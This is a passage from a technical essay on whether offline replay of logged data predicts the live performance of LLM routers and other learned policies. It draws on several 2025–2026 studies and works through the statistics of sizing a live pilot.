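In *Lodestar*, Lim, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose which server should handle each request to a language model. They trained a neural network on logs from two simpler routing rules to predict how long each server would take to start answering. The network was fairly accurate on logged requests it hadn't seen. But when it was used to choose the servers, its predictions became far too optimistic and no longer separated fast servers from slow ones. Its choices changed the servers' queues and caches, which created situations unlike those in the logs. A version that kept retraining during live use cut the average wait by about 29% compared with a leading hand-written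 rule.

| Case | Offline data | Did the policies learn while live? | Did levels agree? | Did rankings agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo!, article schedule | Partial log, random choices | No | Yes | Yes, between articles |
| Yahoo!, three policies | Partial log, random choices | Yes | No | Roughly |
| swissinfo.ch | Partial log | Some did | Not comparable | No |
| ARD | Partial log | Retrained every two days | Not comparable | No |
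| Puffer | Recorded network speeds | Only Fugu, retrained daily | No | No |
| Lodestar, offline version | Partial log | No | No | No, between servers |

Puffer's emulator could calculate an outcome for any choice, but none of these cases used a table with a recorded outcome for every option.

### Model routers still lack a direct comparison

A small search of research papers found no study from 2025 or 2026 that replayed a model router, or any other learning policy, on a full table and then tested it on live traffic. *ParetoBandit*, for example, had no live test.

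*OrcaRouter* at least tests whether replayed learning transfers to new prompts. Four bandit policies learned by replaying a table of 5,000 RouterBench prompts and ten models. They then stopped learning and chose models for 8,400 prompts from another benchmark, RouterArena. Their average scores, which combine accuracy and cost, ranged from 69.8 to 70.7. Always using DeepSeek-chat scored 70.3, so learning from the table gained at most 0.4 points on the new prompts. The submitted router, which also had full feedback on a separate set of prompts, scored 72.1. Rewording a prompt changed the router's choice of model 16.7% of the time, so real users' wording could also change its choices.

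Some teams test a learning policy live without replaying it first. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes a bandit that rearranges product pages, and calls offline comparison of such policies "inherently infeasible" because logs lack the rewards of untried actions. That is too strong, since Yahoo! made the comparison possible by choosing articles at random for some visitors. According to *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026), the fantasy sports company Dream11 tested a bandit live on 6 million users, then used the data to simulate what would happen without one of the bandit's features. Such a simulation is easier to trust if it first reproduces the original policy's live result.

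*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) describes a new public platform that could provide live results for model routers. Several routers each pick a model for a user's prompt, and the two models with the most votes answer it. The user compares the answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the result counts for every router that picked either model. Lai and colleagues argue that routers with high benchmark scores may not choose the answers people prefer.

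However, the voting rule limits what the platform can measure. If four routers pick model A, two pick B and one picks C, users don't see C's answer, even if it would have been the best, so a router that makes unusual but good choices gets little credit for them. The platform reports how often each router takes part in a comparison, which at least shows how much of its behaviour users have judged.

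A recorded answer may differ from the live one even when the prompt is the same. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) shows that a model can answer the same question differently in a logged-in user's session than in a separate call with no memory. Routing tables usually contain answers from separate calls.

### What a correlation of 0.346 means

In October 2026, *CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues) compared replayed and historical business value for search advertising at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. The researchers had trained a language model to rewrite each search in five ways so that the system could find more suitable adverts. Their replay reran the advertising auction with the adverts found using these rewrites.

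Across 1,438 requests, the rank correlation between replayed value and recorded historical value was 0.346, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Historical value is itself unstable, which makes this result less discouraging. Its average correlation for the same searches on different dates was only 0.428. Cheng and colleagues warn that 0.428 isn't a ceiling for replay, since the two figures measure different things. The 0.346 excludes 2,102 requests for which the replayed auction produced no value.

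More importantly, the correlation compares requests rather than policies. Searches for expensive products may be worth more under any policy, and that alone could make the correlation positive. Cheng and colleagues also replayed each request with another user's details. The share of auctions that produced value fell from 40.6% to 32.7%. But among the 700 requests that produced value both ways, the correlation was 0.374 with the right details and 0.351 with the wrong ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

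They also replayed complete policies on 1,000 new requests. The policy trained with their method had an average value of 66.7, compared with 60.3 for the model before this training and 55.0 and 43.3 for two other training methods. They then ran the highest-scoring policy on 10% of live traffic for seven days, and it produced 3.51% more advertiser value than the existing system. Replay had picked a policy that worked, but without live results for the other three, we can't tell whether it ranked the four correctly.

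### Calibrating offline scores against A/B tests

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, September 2026) uses many more live results, from 27 A/B tests of a conversational assistant at Meta, with 489 comparisons between a new version and a control. The versions differed in their model or instructions and didn't learn during the offline test.

Each version responded to the same 4,832 cases from past conversations. A classifier then estimated how likely the user would be to return within six hours. The live outcome was engagement over seven days, which is related to the offline score but different, so the researchers used earlier A/B tests to fit a formula that predicts the live change from the offline change and three other features, including whether the new model is in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one.

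The formula was fixed before its predictions were checked against later tests. It predicted a gain or loss only when its uncertainty range excluded zero. The main check used 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests, and 68 of the comparisons had a clear live gain or loss.

| | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted gains and losses | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Opposite to the live result | 31 | 0 |
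| Live result unclear | 17 | 17 |

The study summarises these results with the F1 score, which penalises both false predictions and missed changes:

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (all predictions + clear live results)

Calibration raised F1 from 34.3% (48/140) to 81.1% (116/143). However, the comparisons weren't independent, and 36 of them came from one A/B test. When each test counts equally, F1 is 16.0% for the raw score and 63.0% after calibration.

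Almost all of the improvement came from the 35 comparisons between models in different tiers. These included all 31 reversed predictions, and calibration got 33 of the 35 right. For the 78 comparisons within a tier, it raised the number of correct predictions only from 23 to 25, and the improvement in F1 could be zero. In an earlier set of A/B tests, removing the tier feature brought the reversals back. The formula mainly corrected a consistent error in how the classifier compared strong and weak models. That correction helps less with Meta's intended uses, choosing between training checkpoints and between sets of instructions, because these mostly involve models in the same tier.

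Live results could reveal a similar error in a router's replay, if the grader consistently overrates one class of model compared with users.

### How a small live pilot can calibrate a replay

A common precaution is to give the policy that scored best in replay a small share of live traffic first. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests about 10%, with an automatic return to the old system if results get worse. This limits the harm from a bad choice, but testing one new policy can't show how well replay ranks policies. A pilot meant to check replay against live results should include policies with a range of replayed scores, from low to high.

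For example, suppose three fixed routers score 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 in replay, and 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56 live. The replayed levels are too high, but the order is right, and the live differences are 60% as large. All three fit the line

live score = 0.14 + 0.6 × replayed score

so we would expect a new router with a replayed score of 0.72 to score about 0.57 live.

However, three policies are too few to trust this line. Even if replay were useless, it would have a 1 in 6 chance of putting three policies in the right order. The chance is 1 in 24 for four policies and 1 in 120 for five. A pilot therefore needs at least four policies to rule out luck at the usual 5% level, and with only four, the order must match perfectly.

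Estimating how well the rankings agree takes many more policies. If the pilot finds a rank correlation of 0.8, the approximate 95% interval depends on the number of policies as follows.

| Policies in the pilot | 95% interval for the rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.32 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.32 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

About twenty policies are enough to tell a useful replay from a poor one. They should be reasonably different, since twenty versions of one router provide little evidence about other designs.

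Each policy also needs enough live traffic. Suppose the policies' true success rates are around 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between policies. With 600 live requests each, random error would also be about 2 points, so even a perfect replay would correlate with the live results at only about 0.71. With 2,400 requests each, the error falls to 1 point and the expected correlation rises to about 0.89. Twenty policies would then need 48,000 live requests.

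For fixed routers, it can be cheaper to send some live requests to random models and use rejection replay, as Yahoo! did with articles. With eleven models, 26,400 randomly routed requests would give about 2,400 matches for each router, however many routers are compared. But this method gives many users a worse answer, and it can't show how users or servers would react if one router handled all the traffic.

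A learning policy needs its own live traffic, and the evaluator should compare its live score with a replay of the same number of rounds. Since a single live run may be lucky or unlucky, the evaluator should also replay the policy on the data in many different orders. A live score far outside the range of replayed scores suggests a mismatch that is not just luck.

If the replayed results differ from the pilot's, the evaluator can look for the cause by running every model on the pilot's prompts and replaying the policies on the resulting table. For 2,400 prompts and eleven models, that takes 26,400 calls. If the new replay matches the live results, the original table probably had the wrong mix of prompts or outdated answers. If it still doesn't match, the more likely causes are grader scores that don't match users' judgments, delayed or missing feedback, or choices that affect later requests.
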